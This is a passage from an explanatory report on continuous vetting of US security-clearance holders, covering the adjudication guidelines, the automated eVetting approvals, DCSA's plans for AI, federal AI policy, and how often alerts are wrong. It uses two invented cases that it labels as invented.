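| J. Criminal conduct | Evidence of a crime, even without a charge | No reliable evidence that the person did it |
| K. Handling protected information | Storing secrets in an unauthorized place | An accident, promptly reported, with no sign of a leak or a pattern |
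| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign government | Giving up the work on learning of the conflict |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system | An unintentional act, promptly corrected and reported |

The examples are not automatic rules. A debt can raise a concern under Guideline F without making the person ineligible. One serious matter can be enough for an unfavorable decision, even if it happened long ago. Under Guideline E, credible adverse information in different areas may also support a finding of poor judgment, even if none of it would be enough alone. An alert about a debt can therefore lead an adjudicator to look again at an old arrest.

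Under the directive's overall approach, the "whole-person concept", adjudicators should consider all available, reliable information, favorable and unfavorable. They weigh how serious, frequent and recent any conduct was, the circumstances, the person's age and motive, and how willingly the person took part. They also consider whether the person has changed, whether someone could use the conduct to pressure the person, and how likely it is to happen again.

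SEAD 4 adds questions for people who already hold eligibility, as nearly everyone with an alert does. The adjudicator considers whether the person reported the matter voluntarily, answered truthfully and completely, sought help and followed professional advice, and has improved their behavior. The adjudicator also considers whether the problem is resolved or likely to be, and whether to suspend eligibility while the case is open. A worker can influence most of these factors after the event, so how they respond to an alert can matter as much as the conduct behind it.

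A few rules leave less room for judgment. The Bond Amendment, a 2008 law, prohibits agencies from granting or renewing eligibility for anyone who unlawfully uses controlled substances or is addicted to them, and it allows no waiver. Unless an agency grants a waiver, the law also bars some people from the most restricted categories of information, including anyone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year.

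### Doubt and the burden of proof

Eligibility must be "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and under SEAD 4 "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". Doubt therefore counts against the worker, unlike in a criminal trial, where reasonable doubt helps the accused. To find the worker eligible, the adjudicator must reach "an affirmative determination that the individual is an acceptable security risk". The adjudicator can deny eligibility without proving that the worker is dangerous, or even that danger is more likely than not.

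Suppose an adjudicator thinks a worker is 80 percent likely to have a gambling problem under control. The worker would win an ordinary lawsuit, where the more likely account prevails, but under SEAD 4 the remaining 20 percent could justify revocation. In practice, much of the burden falls on the worker, who has the bank statements, treatment records or court papers that could remove the doubt. Guideline F makes this explicit for a disputed debt, which counts as mitigated only if the person has a reasonable basis for the dispute and supplies documents or evidence of efforts to resolve it.

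The rule cannot literally mean any doubt, because nobody can be certain how another person will behave. The rest of the directive is less strict. It calls for "an overall common sense judgment", many of its mitigating conditions require only that a problem be "unlikely to recur", and it allows exceptions for people who fall short of the full standard. SEAD 4 does not specify how much doubt is too much, so two careful adjudicators could read the same file and disagree.

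The case for the rule is that wrongly trusting someone could expose secrets and endanger lives, while wrongly revoking a clearance mainly harms the worker and their employer. This argument is strongest when the adjudicator has solid facts and must predict what the person will do. It is weaker when the doubt comes from poor-quality records, because better checking could remove the doubt without risk to anyone.

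### Possible outcomes

SEAD 4 and the 2020 memo together allow the following results.

| Outcome | Effect on the worker | Status under the 2020 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Keeps eligibility | Closed, no action taken |
| Monitor | Keeps eligibility while security staff watch the matter | "Exception assigned" if monitoring is a formal condition; otherwise not specified |
| Warn | Keeps eligibility, with notice that another incident may lead to revocation | Not specified |
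| Add a condition | Keeps eligibility subject to measures such as counseling or regular financial statements | Closed, exception assigned |
| Waive | Keeps eligibility despite a serious problem, because the benefit clearly outweighs the concern | Closed, exception assigned |
| Suspend | Loses eligibility until a final decision | Closed, eligibility suspended or revoked |
| Revoke | Loses eligibility | Closed, eligibility suspended or revoked |

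The memo treats an alert as closed after a suspension, even though the main question is still undecided. A count of open alerts may therefore leave out suspended people who are still waiting for an answer.

The ODNI standards require a federal employee to approve a condition, waiver, suspension or revocation and to sign a warning letter. They also reserve the statement of reasons for federal employees. This written notice explains a proposed revocation and gives the worker a chance to contest it. The standards do not reserve validation or triage, so contractors may be able to do both if general federal rules on outsourcing allow it.

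The worker can lose access before any of these decisions is final, because the worker's own agency can suspend it locally while the adjudicator is still considering eligibility. Contractor employees can also lose income as a result. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, an August 2026 article on ClearedJobs.Net, explains that federal rules do not require a company to dismiss a flagged employee but give the employee no right to pay, paid leave or other work.

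The Defense Department's pilot is one of the few sources on how cases end. GAO reported that by February 2017 the department had completed action on 1,307 cases that began with valid alerts. It closed 859 of them, or 66 percent, with a favorable decision and a note in the worker's record. In another 375, or 29 percent, the worker had left or no longer needed access. Only 62, or 5 percent, ended in a revocation, a condition or a warning. GAO did not report those three outcomes separately, so the number of people who lost their clearances is unknown. The remaining 11 cases are unexplained.

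Many of the 375 cases in which the person left may have ended without a judgment on the alert. Under ODNI's standards, agencies should now generally stop adjudicating when someone leaves government work. If a worker instead moves to an agency that becomes their primary one, that agency must resolve any open alert. This requirement may contribute to the delays contractors report when employees with unresolved alerts try to change positions.

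### An invented case: the wrong person's arrest

Thomas Alan Walker is an engineer at a defense contractor in Virginia and has a secret clearance. He is not yet enrolled in Rap Back, so criminal checks on him rely on biographical details. The software finds an Ohio county court record for the arrest of a "Tom Walker" for misdemeanor theft. The record has the engineer's birth date but no middle name or Social Security number, and the matching rule accepts "Tom" for "Thomas". The arrest is three weeks old, within the five-year limit in DCSA's rule for misdemeanors, and the system produces an alert.

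The analyst finds no report of an arrest in Walker's file, so the matter looks new. She requests the court records, which list the defendant's middle name as Edward and show that he has lived at an address in Ohio for ten years. Walker's questionnaire shows he lived in Virginia throughout that time. The analyst concludes that the arrest belongs to someone else, her supervisor agrees, and the alert is marked "closed, no action taken". Nobody contacts Walker or his company. The alert was a false positive because it named the wrong person.

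Now suppose that the court's file has as little detail as the database entry. The analyst cannot rule Walker out, so she sends a report to his facility security officer. Walker says that he has never been arrested and supplies timesheets showing that he was at work in Virginia that day. An investigator has his fingerprints compared with those the Ohio police took, and they don't match. The adjudicator closes the case under Guideline J because no reliable evidence shows that Walker committed the offense. By then he may have waited weeks for a transfer. If DCSA had asked for a new questionnaire and he had missed the 30-day limit, he would have lost access.

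The case is hardest when there are no fingerprints or timesheets. The adjudicator then has an official record that might be Walker's and a denial that might be false. The better reading of SEAD 4 and SEAD 6 is that the agency should keep looking or close the alert, though neither directive states this explicitly. Under SEAD 4, official records count as evidence of criminal conduct, and a cautious adjudicator could treat the unresolved match as a doubt and decide against Walker. But adjudicators must also rely on reliable information about the person, which a record that nobody can connect to Walker is not. Under SEAD 6, it is the agency's job to verify whose record it is.

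Whoever closes the case should record that the Ohio arrest is not Walker's. Otherwise the next criminal check could return the same record and start the process again.

### An invented case: a debt caused by medical bills

Karen Lewis is a civilian analyst at the Defense Department with a top secret clearance. After her son's emergency surgery, her insurer refused to pay part of the cost, and she put the hospital bills on three credit cards. She then fell seven months behind on payments. The annual credit check finds $27,000 in overdue debt, above the $20,000 threshold that Dennis described.

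The analyst quickly confirms that the Social Security number on the credit report is Lewis's, that the total exceeds the threshold, and that she has not reported the debt. The alert is valid, but the analyst can see only card balances and missed payments. The report would look the same if Lewis had spent the money on gambling, which SEAD 4 lists among the problems that financial distress can indicate. The alert suggests no immediate danger, so she keeps her access while her security manager asks her for an explanation.

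Lewis sends the hospital bills, the insurer's letter and her card statements. She also sends an agreement, made two months before the alert, to pay the card companies $450 a month, along with proof of her first two payments. No further investigation is necessary, and the file goes to an adjudicator.

Her inability to pay is a potentially disqualifying condition under Guideline F. An unexpected medical emergency can mitigate it, but only if she "acted responsibly under the circumstances". The repayment agreement is her best evidence of that, because she made it before anyone asked about the debt. The agreement also supports another mitigating condition, a good-faith effort to repay. Her failure to report the debt counts against her. Even with no further interest, she will need five years to repay $27,000, so the adjudicator has to predict whether she will keep paying.

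Lewis will most likely keep her clearance, perhaps with a warning. A more cautious adjudicator could make it conditional on her submitting regular financial statements. If she had ignored her creditors and sent no documents, the same surgery and debt could have led to a statement of reasons and then revocation.

A year later, after twelve more payments, Lewis still owes $21,600. If the card companies still list the whole balance as overdue, the next credit check will produce another alert. The second analyst can close it quickly as a known matter if the first reviewers recorded the cause of the debt and the repayment plan. If they wrote only "closed, no action taken", Lewis may have to explain everything again.

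## Which vetting decisions are made without a person, and what do the rules require?

Software already approves some applicants for federal jobs and secret clearances without anyone reading the file. No public source describes a system that refuses or revokes a clearance on its own. eVetting, the main system for automated decisions, sends a case to an adjudicator when it finds something its rules do not allow. DCSA is extending automation to temporary clearances and public trust jobs, and it wants artificial intelligence to prepare more of the material that adjudicators read.

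Most of this automation concerns applicants, but continuous vetting also produces favorable decisions by default. When a record falls below a threshold, no alert reaches an analyst and the worker keeps their eligibility. Under the debt rule that Dennis described, a worker with $19,000 in overdue debts would pass the annual credit check without anyone looking at the accounts.

### How eVetting decides a case

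The Defense Department developed eVetting, then called "electronic adjudication," to approve straightforward cases. PERSEREC, the department's personnel security research center, later worked with other agencies to turn it into a service for the whole executive branch. According to DCSA's *e-Adjudication*, an interagency group began writing common rules for it in May 2016. The service covers Tier 1 investigations, for low-risk jobs and building passes, and Tier 3 investigations, for secret clearances.

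The software reads the applicant's questionnaire and the investigators' report. For each answer and each record check, a written rule lists the acceptable values. If every value is acceptable, the software approves the applicant. Otherwise, it sends the whole case to a person. Baweja, Morse and colleagues (2020) stress in *eAdjudication*, a PERSEREC study, that the software does not investigate or weigh mitigating facts. An adjudicator reviews the case whether the applicant admitted using illegal drugs or misremembered the month they graduated.

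The researchers ran the rules on 6,331 Tier 3 cases that adjudicators had already decided, most from investigations that closed in October and November 2018. Adjudicators had approved all but one of these applicants. The software approved 224, or 3.5 percent, and would have sent the rest to a person. For Tier 1 cases, it approved about 16 percent. The table gives common reasons for referral in the Tier 3 test. A case could fail several rules.

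| Reason for referral | Cases |
|---|---|
| Investigators' overall rating was anything other than "no issues" | 4,248 |
| The file contained checks outside the standard set | 2,421 |
| Credit check | 1,390 |
| Employment check | 1,169 |
| A relative's citizenship was not American | 1,114 |
| Answer about registering for the military draft | 1,028 |
| Applicant reported a police record in the past seven years | 683 |

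Some of these referrals came from badly written rules. For example, the software referred boys under 18 for not having registered for the draft, which the law did not yet require. Correcting that rule produced only five more approvals, because most of the affected cases also failed another rule.

Baweja and colleagues then tried looser rules. One change accepted an employment inquiry returned as undeliverable. Another accepted cases that investigators had rated "E", a code the study describes as "other disqualifying issues", because these cases tended to fail the same rules as those with no issues. Together the changes raised approvals to 787, or 12.4 percent, with 196 of them due to accepting the "E" rating. If officials adopted that change, many more applicants would get a secret clearance without an adjudicator reading the file, so the people who write the rules have more influence over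 these cases than any adjudicator.

None of the approvals in either test contradicted an unfavorable human decision. That is weak evidence of safety, because the Tier 3 sample held only one unfavorable case, an applicant whose reply to a statement of reasons was still pending. A program that approved all 6,331 applicants would have made only one mistake by this measure. The Tier 1 sample added twelve unfavorable cases, including mild outcomes such as warning letters. Rules that wrongly approve one unfavorable case in ten would still approve none of the thirteen in about a quarter of such tests.

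The comparison also treats the adjudicators' decisions as correct. If an adjudicator and the software both approved someone who later leaked secrets, that would count as a success. The study therefore measures how closely the rules follow human decisions, not how well the rules or the adjudicators pick out trustworthy people.

### How widely agencies use it

In fiscal 2025, 34 agencies used eVetting to make 102,100 favorable decisions, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) memo *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026). Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA carried out about 426,000 secret-level and 423,000 suitability investigations that year. If the automated approvals all came from those two groups, they made up about one case in eight. This comparison is rough because the decision and investigation counts may not cover the same cases.

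Adoption grew from 12 agencies in fiscal 2018 to 39 by June 2026, out of a target of 68. The Performance Accountability Council set October 2026 as the date for full adoption. To meet it, 29 more agencies would have had to join within a few months, but only two had joined in the previous three months.

OPM wants agencies to use eVetting wherever they can, and it plans to use adoption figures to decide which agencies to contact. Under Knouff's memo, an agency that declines should base its decision on "demonstrable data" rather than internal preferences or unsupported concerns. An agency that prefers to have people review simple cases must therefore justify the extra work. The memo does not require similar evidence, such as a manual check on a sample of eVetting's approvals, from agencies that use the service.

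### Interim clearances and public trust decisions

Other automated decisions come earlier in the process. RAND, a research organization, lists up to six steps in personnel vetting, from a conditional job offer to enrollment in continuous vetting. The third is an initial screening, which can lead to a preliminary determination (a provisional decision to trust someone in a job) or an interim clearance (temporary access to classified information). Both let a person start work before the background investigation ends.

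Overbaugh described two changes that DCSA is making before the full Trusted Workforce 2.0 system arrives in fiscal 2028. One lets "eligible individuals" in certain public trust cases move automatically through initial vetting to a decision, under written rules. The other uses automated rules to give eligible people an interim secret clearance while the investigation continues. DCSA also planned an eVetting service for preliminary determinations, and the council scheduled the service for August 2026. The public trust change and the eVetting service may overlap, but officials describe both too briefly to be sure.

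| System | What it decides | What happens to other cases | Status in official documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| eVetting for completed investigations | Final approval for a low-risk job or secret clearance | A person reviews them | In use at 39 agencies by June 2026 |
| eVetting for preliminary determinations | Whether someone may start work early | Not stated | Planned for August 2026 |
| Rule-based public trust decisions | Approval in certain public trust cases | Not stated | Being introduced before fiscal 2028 |
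| Rule-based interim secret clearances | Temporary access during the investigation | Not stated | Being introduced before fiscal 2028 |
| AI tools for reviewers | Small decisions within a case | A person makes the main decision | In development; extent of current use not public |

Overbaugh's testimony does not suggest that anyone will be refused under the new rules, but he did not explain what happens to people who fail them. They most likely wait, either for a person to make the preliminary determination or for the full investigation. In early 2026, preliminary determinations for high-risk public trust jobs took a little over three weeks, while the whole vetting process took nearly five months. Waiting that long can have a similar effect to a refusal, because the candidate may take another job or the employer may choose someone else. Nobody will have found the candidate untrustworthy, so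 there may be no decision to contest.

Automated interim clearances carry a different risk because they rest on early checks alone, whereas eVetting software currently reads a completed investigation. The holder can see classified information before an investigator has spoken to a former employer or a neighbor. This risk also existed when people granted interim clearances, but automation removes the one person who might have noticed something odd in the questionnaire and makes it easier to grant early access to large numbers of people.

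### DCSA's plans for AI

eVetting follows fixed rules. DCSA's newer plans involve artificial intelligence, and officials have described them mostly in general terms. Mark Nehmer, who spoke in June 2026 of using AI for "little tiny decisions", also said that it could cut parts of vetting from "months to hours". A human reviewer would receive "a package of evidence". As Defense One reported, the evidence should support the conclusion that a senior analyst would reach.

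The time saving may come more from vetting companies than from vetting workers. DCSA also decides whether companies may handle classified contracts, and Nehmer was speaking about both kinds of vetting. He estimated that a recent law on defense purchasing would require the agency to process about 43,000 clearance requests a year. DCSA carried out more than ten times as many clearance investigations of individuals in fiscal 2025, so his number probably refers to companies. He gave no figures for how much time AI has saved in a worker's case or how often the small decisions are right.

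In a strategic plan published the same month, DCSA (2026) promised that "people will own every trust decision" and that technology will "sharpen and accelerate the work". The agency plans to give adjudicators tools that support their decisions and route cases by risk, and to eliminate "low-value manual effort".

Read literally, the promise conflicts with eVetting, which exists to approve people without manual review. The plan does not define the phrase. DCSA may mean that people own a decision when they write the rules and answer for the results, which would allow many approvals that no adjudicator has seen. Or the promise may apply only to cases that reach an adjudicator.

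DCSA wants at least ten AI pilot projects in regular use across the agency by March 2027, with measurable savings in cost or time. It does not name the projects, and some may be unrelated to vetting workers. For vetting, DCSA promises in its plan to "prove the quality" behind faster work, but the listed targets cover productivity, speed, virtual interviews and a single shared record, and none measures how often a decision is wrong.

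### The rule on unverified information

Two Security Executive Agent Directives (SEADs) limit what an agency may do with information it has not verified. The intelligence director issues these directives as Security Executive Agent, the role that sets clearance policy. SEAD 5, *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), has the clearer wording. Under it, no unfavorable personnel security action "shall be taken solely on uncorroborated or unverified discrepant information". The rule applies only to social media information collected under that directive.

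SEAD 6 governs the automated checks. In its 2020 answers to common questions, ODNI quotes the directive as requiring that results go to the sponsoring agency "for analysis of adjudicative relevance". The agency then determines whether the information meets the thresholds for further investigation or adjudication. ODNI itself adds that no action will rest solely on the findings "without follow-up and review" under the adjudicative guidelines.

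For unfavorable actions, SEAD 5 requires corroboration or verification of the information itself. ODNI's statement about the automated checks applies to any action, but it requires follow-up and review, which an agency could carry out without settling whether a disputed record was right.

SEAD 5 also defines "reasonably exhaustive efforts", the standard that SEAD 6 sets for confirming whom a record belongs to. The phrase means the "appropriate level" of effort to resolve an issue or corroborate conflicting information, which can include several attempts, questions to the person's references and new leads from elsewhere in the investigation. Investigators decide how much effort is appropriate, but they can't stop at the first plausible match. When a social media post raises a possible disqualifying issue, they must expand their work until they fully resolve it.

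None of this wording requires a person to do the verifying. SEAD 5 directs agency heads to automate the collection, analysis and reporting of social media information "to the greatest extent practicable". Software could compare a court record with a worker's address history and report that the two match. It is debatable whether that would count as verification, especially if the software relied on the same incomplete details that produced the original match.

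Under ODNI's 2024 management standards, only federal employees may suspend or revoke a clearance or issue a statement of reasons. These standards are the strongest barrier to automated refusal of a clearance. They do not rule out automated approval, or the use of software for much of the work before an employee signs the decision.

ODNI's 2024 privacy notice requires agencies using its system to follow the federal vetting guidelines, the investigative standards and, where they apply, the Director of National Intelligence's directives. It sets no separate standard for how thorough an official's evaluation must be.

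### Federal policy on AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget set general rules for agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess these systems' likely effects, test them before use and monitor them afterward. They must also train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to seek a remedy or appeal.

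A program that recommended revoking clearances would seem to fit that description, since losing a clearance can end someone's career. But two limits on the memo's scope may exclude much of vetting.

The first concerns national security systems, which the memo does not cover. By law, these include systems that agencies protect under the procedures for classified information and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. The second group excludes routine administrative software, such as payroll or personnel management programs. ODNI's system holds some classified records, so it probably falls outside the memo. DCSA's services for public trust jobs look much more like personnel management, so the memo is more likely to cover any AI in them. DCSA's clearance systems fall somewhere between, and coverage may vary by component.

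The second limit is the memo's definition of AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. eVetting compares each value in a file with a list of acceptable ones, so it appears to fall outside the policy however many people it approves. The thresholds in continuous vetting would too. A tool that used machine learning to summarize a court file for an adjudicator would count as AI, but an agency could argue that the summary was not a "principal basis" for the decision because a person made the decision. The policy therefore applies most clearly to a system in which AI decides the case, which DCSA says it does not intend to build.

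In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in national security systems, alongside a national security memorandum. It prohibits some uses, sets minimum safeguards for high-impact ones and has a category for AI that affects federal personnel. If it applied in full, it could fill part of the gap that the budget office's memo leaves. But the framework grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump also ordered a review of actions taken under that order but did not name the framework. It is unclear how far the framework still binds agencies, so it offers clearance holders little assurance.

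### "Machines may approve, only people may refuse"

The arrangements for clearances come close to letting machines approve applicants while reserving refusals for people. The best argument for this is that a fair refusal requires judgment that fixed rules cannot supply. Under SEAD 4, adjudicators weigh motive, circumstances and change over time. eVetting would treat Karen Lewis's hospital debts the same as a gambler's. A federal employee who proposes a refusal can read her explanation and has to put reasons in writing.

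Barring software from refusing people also limits the damage from a bad rule. When the software wrongly stopped boys under 18 over draft registration, adjudicators had extra work. If it could have refused people, it would have rejected these boys even though they had obeyed the law.

Wrong approvals are harder to discover than wrong refusals, because an applicant whom the software wrongly approves has no reason to complain. Continuous vetting can reveal the problem later if an arrest or unpaid debt produces an alert. It helps less when the person's conduct has left no record, as with Snowden, because eVetting and continuous vetting both depend largely on records. A manual review of randomly chosen approvals would at least show how often adjudicators disagree with the software.

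Automatic approval can also be unfair to applicants who are not refused, because some wait longer than others. In the PERSEREC test, a relative's foreign citizenship sent 1,114 of 6,331 applicants, more than one in six, to human review. Mexico was the most common country involved. Foreign relatives can matter under Guideline B, so a rule that ignored them would be hard to defend. But adjudicators eventually approved all, or all but one, of these applicants. As more agencies use eVetting to fill jobs quickly, applicants with foreign relatives will wait longer on average than those without, even though almost none of them will be a concern.

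The hardest problem for the principle is that a refusal often depends on many smaller decisions. Before an adjudicator opens a file, software may have matched a record to the worker, ranked the case by risk and selected the documents that seem most relevant. None of these steps is itself a refusal, but each can make one more likely. Their influence depends partly on how readily reviewers accept the software's output.

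Suppose an AI tool prepares Lewis's file. It correctly lists seven months of missed payments and $27,000 in overdue debt, but leaves out the repayment agreement because it classified the agreement as routine correspondence. The adjudicator sees no sign that Lewis acted responsibly and proposes revocation, and a federal employee signs the statement of reasons. This process meets every formal requirement for a human decision. The adjudicator would have had to open the original documents to catch the omission, and DCSA has not said whether that counts as "low-value manual effort".

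## How often are alerts wrong, and what do they miss?

Officials' main public accounts of continuous vetting do not give the share of alerts that are wrong. The government charts how many alerts analysts triage each quarter and how many of those concern something it did not already know about, but neither count shows whether the underlying records were accurate or belonged to the worker. Better evidence comes from two Defense Department pilots in the 2010s and from studies of the credit and criminal records that the systems search. Missed problems are even harder to count, because a worker whose trouble leaves no record looks the same in the data as a worker with no trouble.

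### Four kinds of false positive

A false positive is an alert that should not have led to concern. That can happen in four ways.

| Kind | Example | Public evidence on how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Another man's arrest, attached to an engineer with a similar name | No rate from either main system |
| Wrong record | A dismissed charge that a clerk entered as a conviction | No rate for alerts, but studies of the source data exist |
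| Already known | An arrest that the worker reported the next day | A quarterly chart with no numbers beside its bars |
| True but unimportant | An old debt that the worker is steadily repaying | Outcomes from one pilot, and one department's risk ratings |

Validation should catch alerts about the wrong person and alerts about known matters, but a wrong record can pass every check.

The categories can also overlap. If a credit bureau merges two people's files, the report may list the worker's own Social Security number and a stranger's unpaid loan. An analyst would find that the report matches the worker but includes a debt that isn't theirs.

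An error rate can mislead unless the agency says what it counts as an error. Suppose that, of 1,000 alerts, 50 are about the wrong person, 100 are based on wrong records, 250 are about known matters, 450 are about trivial ones and 150 are about serious new problems. If the agency counts only alerts about the wrong person as errors, its error rate is 5 percent. The rate rises to 15 percent if it also counts alerts based on wrong records, to 40 percent if it adds those about known matters, and to 85 percent if it adds those about trivial ones.

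### No published validation rate

DCSA has acknowledged that some alerts are false. William Lietzau, then its director, told reporters in October 2021 that human analysts had to sort out "false hits," according to Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'*, but he did not say how common they were.

Later testimony to Congress dealt with speed. In *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0*, his written statement as DCSA's director, Cattler (2024) told senators that continuous vetting finds and reduces risk in "days and weeks, rather than years." Milancy Harris, a senior defense official, made a similar claim about early detection in the Senate Intelligence Committee's record of that hearing (2026). Senators spent most of the session on the delays to DCSA's new IT system. In February 2026, Overbaugh gave a House committee detailed figures for investigations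 and backlogs but none for the accuracy of alerts.

Finding records sooner is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the alerts are accurate. A system could report an arrest within an hour and still attribute it to the wrong person.

DCSA may have a validation rate that it has not released, since its analysts decide every day whether alerts are valid. Government-wide figures would be harder to compile because the four statuses that agencies must record do not separate mistaken alerts from minor ones. GAO has also found vetting data unreliable more generally, as the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 acknowledged.

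### DCSA's quarterly alert counts

The Performance Accountability Council publishes a bar chart of DCSA's alerts for every quarter from July–September 2022 to April–June 2026. Each bar is divided into "actionable alerts (not previously known)" and "reported alerts," which concern matters that the worker or someone else had already reported.

The council's chart has no numbers beside its bars, so it doesn't give an exact count for any quarter or an exact split between the two parts. Its scale ends at 180,000, which should be more than any quarter's total. DCSA says it continuously vetted about 4.18 million people in fiscal 2025, so 180,000 alerts in a quarter would be one for every 23 people. If the true totals are anywhere near that, they are hard to reconcile with Dennis's remark that a "very low percentage" of clearance holders ever generate an alert, unless a small number of people account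 for many alerts each.

The bars could rise without workers having become less trustworthy. The Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY23 Q4* (2023) predicted that the number of alerts would grow as agencies enrolled more people. The population covered by the chart may also have changed. The council's update with data through October–December 2025 labeled the alerts "NSS," which probably stands for "national security sensitive," but the next two updates dropped the label. The newer totals may therefore include public trust workers, whom agencies were enrolling in large numbers at about that time.

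"Actionable" is a misleading label because here it means only that nobody had reported the matter. Thomas Walker, the engineer in the invented case, could not have reported the Ohio arrest because it was not his. If analysts counted his alert before discovering the mistake, it would go into the "actionable" part of the bar, as would nearly every other wrong-person alert counted that early. A drunk-driving arrest that a worker reported promptly would go into the other part, even though it was real and might be serious.

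The split therefore depends heavily on how well workers report their own problems. If DCSA persuaded more of them to report arrests immediately, the share of "actionable" alerts would fall even though the software had not changed.

The council also does not say whether the alerts it counts as "triaged" in the chart include those that analysts reject during validation. The chart therefore either contains an unknown number of mistaken matches or leaves out the alerts that would be most useful for judging the software.

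### What two pilots found

One of the few published results on what automated checks find comes from a small Army pilot of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES), a forerunner of today's systems. According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), the pilot covered 3,370 service members, civilian employees and contractors. It found unreported derogatory information (information that counts against a person) on 21.7 percent of them, or about 730 people. Three percent, or about 100 people, had problems serious enough that their clearances were suspended or revoked.

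The U.S. Army has described what is probably the same pilot on its personnel security website. The pilot began in July 2011 with a small group. ACES supplied the analysis and reports, the Army's central clearance office judged the results, and staff sent some cases to a counterintelligence unit. Because people made the final decisions, the 3 percent figure deserves more weight than a raw count of database hits would.

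Supporters of continuous vetting had good reason to cite these results, because more than one person in five had something on record that the Army had not heard about and that self-reporting had failed to reveal. But the results are a poor guide to how many alerts a mature system should produce, or how many will be right.

One reason is that a first search picks up years of accumulated records. Suppose 4 percent of workers acquire a new derogatory record each year, and their last investigation was five years ago on average. The first search would find something on roughly 20 percent of them. A search of the same group a year later would find something new on about 4 percent.

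The published summary also leaves out how the Army chose the 3,370 people. If the Army chose units with known problems, or people due for reinvestigation, the rate would be higher than in the whole workforce. The summary does not report how many records the staff discarded for belonging to someone else. It also does not separate suspensions from revocations, although a suspended worker can get the clearance back.

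GAO reported 62 revocations, conditions and warnings from the Defense Department's later pilot of Mirador, or about one for every 8,000 people enrolled. The rate of suspensions and revocations in the Army pilot was much higher, at about one in 33. Higher thresholds, unfinished cases and differences in which outcomes were counted could all contribute to the gap. Because the rates differ so much, it would be unwise to apply either to the several million people enrolled now.

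The Mirador pilot provides better evidence about alerts that are true but unimportant. Every completed case had passed validation, yet of the 921 cases with a known decision, the department closed 93 percent favorably.

Some of these cases were surely worth checking. In the other invented case, Karen Lewis's hospital debts would also end in a favorable decision, but her adjudicator could not have known that without asking her to explain them. The 93 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of decided cases that were unimportant from the start. ExecutiveGov reported that 92 percent of Homeland Security's alerts were rated low-risk. That figure has a similar limitation, since a low-risk alert may be accurate or mistaken.

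### Errors in credit reports

No published study measures how often continuous vetting alerts are based on wrong records, but research on the underlying data gives some idea of the risk.

The largest careful study of credit reports was sent to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission in December 2012. Researchers recruited 1,001 consumers, chosen to resemble the range of people with credit reports, and reviewed with them 2,968 reports from the three national credit bureaus. When a consumer found an error that might affect a credit score, the researchers helped file a dispute and then checked whether the bureau changed the report.

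- 26 percent of consumers found at least one potentially important error
- 21 percent got a bureau to change at least one report
- 13 percent saw a credit score change as a result
- 5 percent improved enough that a lender might have offered them a better rate

In January 2015, the commission followed up with 121 consumers whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Thirty-seven now accepted that the disputed information was right, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. An error rate based on the number of corrections could therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

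Newer surveys report more errors but use weaker samples. In 2021, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their credit reports, and 34 percent of nearly 6,000 found at least one mistake. Many were in personal details such as addresses. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44 percent found mistakes. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and most of the reported errors were unconfirmed.

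Most mistakes in credit reports are far too small to cross the $20,000 threshold that Dennis described, so it doesn't follow that a fifth of credit alerts are false. An error could also hide a debt and prevent a warranted alert.

Even a rare error can produce many false alerts when the system checks millions of people every year. Suppose one worker in 2,000 has a false debt on their credit report that is large enough to cross the threshold. Annual checks on 4 million people would then produce 2,000 false alerts. If another 20,000 workers have real overdue debts of that size, one in eleven credit alerts would be based on a wrong record. An analyst who only compared the credit report with the threshold would accept all 2,000 false alerts as valid.

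A worker can usually disprove a wrongly reported debt with papers from the lender. Criminal records pose a different problem, because their most common fault is missing information.

### Arrests with no outcome

When police arrest someone, they send the details to the state repository and the FBI, usually within days. A prosecutor or court reports the outcome later, sometimes after months, and that report must be linked to the original arrest. If the link fails, the record still shows only the arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted the person.

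This was once very common. In a June 2006 report on criminal background checks, the US Attorney General estimated that about half of the records in the FBI's national index lacked a final outcome. GAO's February 2015 report, *Criminal History Records*, showed some improvement. Twenty states said that more than three quarters of their arrest records had outcomes in 2012, up from sixteen in 2006. Most states were still at or below three quarters, or had no figure. States have continued to improve their systems, so records are probably more complete today, but a worker's old arrest may date from when the gaps were largest.

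An alert about an arrest that omits the outcome can be accurate and pass validation, because the police did arrest the person on that date. It misleads only because a reader may assume that the case is still open or ended badly.

Rap Back does not solve this problem, because a fingerprint match cannot show how a case ended. When an alert about a new arrest includes the person's whole criminal history, the analyst may receive several incomplete old records at once.

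Missing outcomes can also cause errors in the worker's favor. If a court never reports a conviction, an adjudicator may treat a proven crime as an unproven allegation. The remedy in both cases is to get the court file, which takes longer than reading a database entry.

### A name on a watch list

Software that looks for a rare group using names alone can flag the wrong people, as one well-documented case shows. TransUnion, one of the three credit bureaus, sold lenders a service that compared customers' first and last names, but not their birth dates, with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people barred from doing business in the United States. The resulting lawsuit, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, reached the Supreme Court in 2021 on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained a misleading alert. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his dissent that the company could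 not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate.

DCSA and ODNI use more identifying details than TransUnion did, so their matches should be far more accurate. The TransUnion case is still relevant to the terrorism check because hardly any cleared workers belong on a terrorism list, but many share a name with someone who does. When true matches are that rare, mistaken matches can make up most of the alerts even if the error rate is low.

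### Why most alerts can be false when the software is accurate

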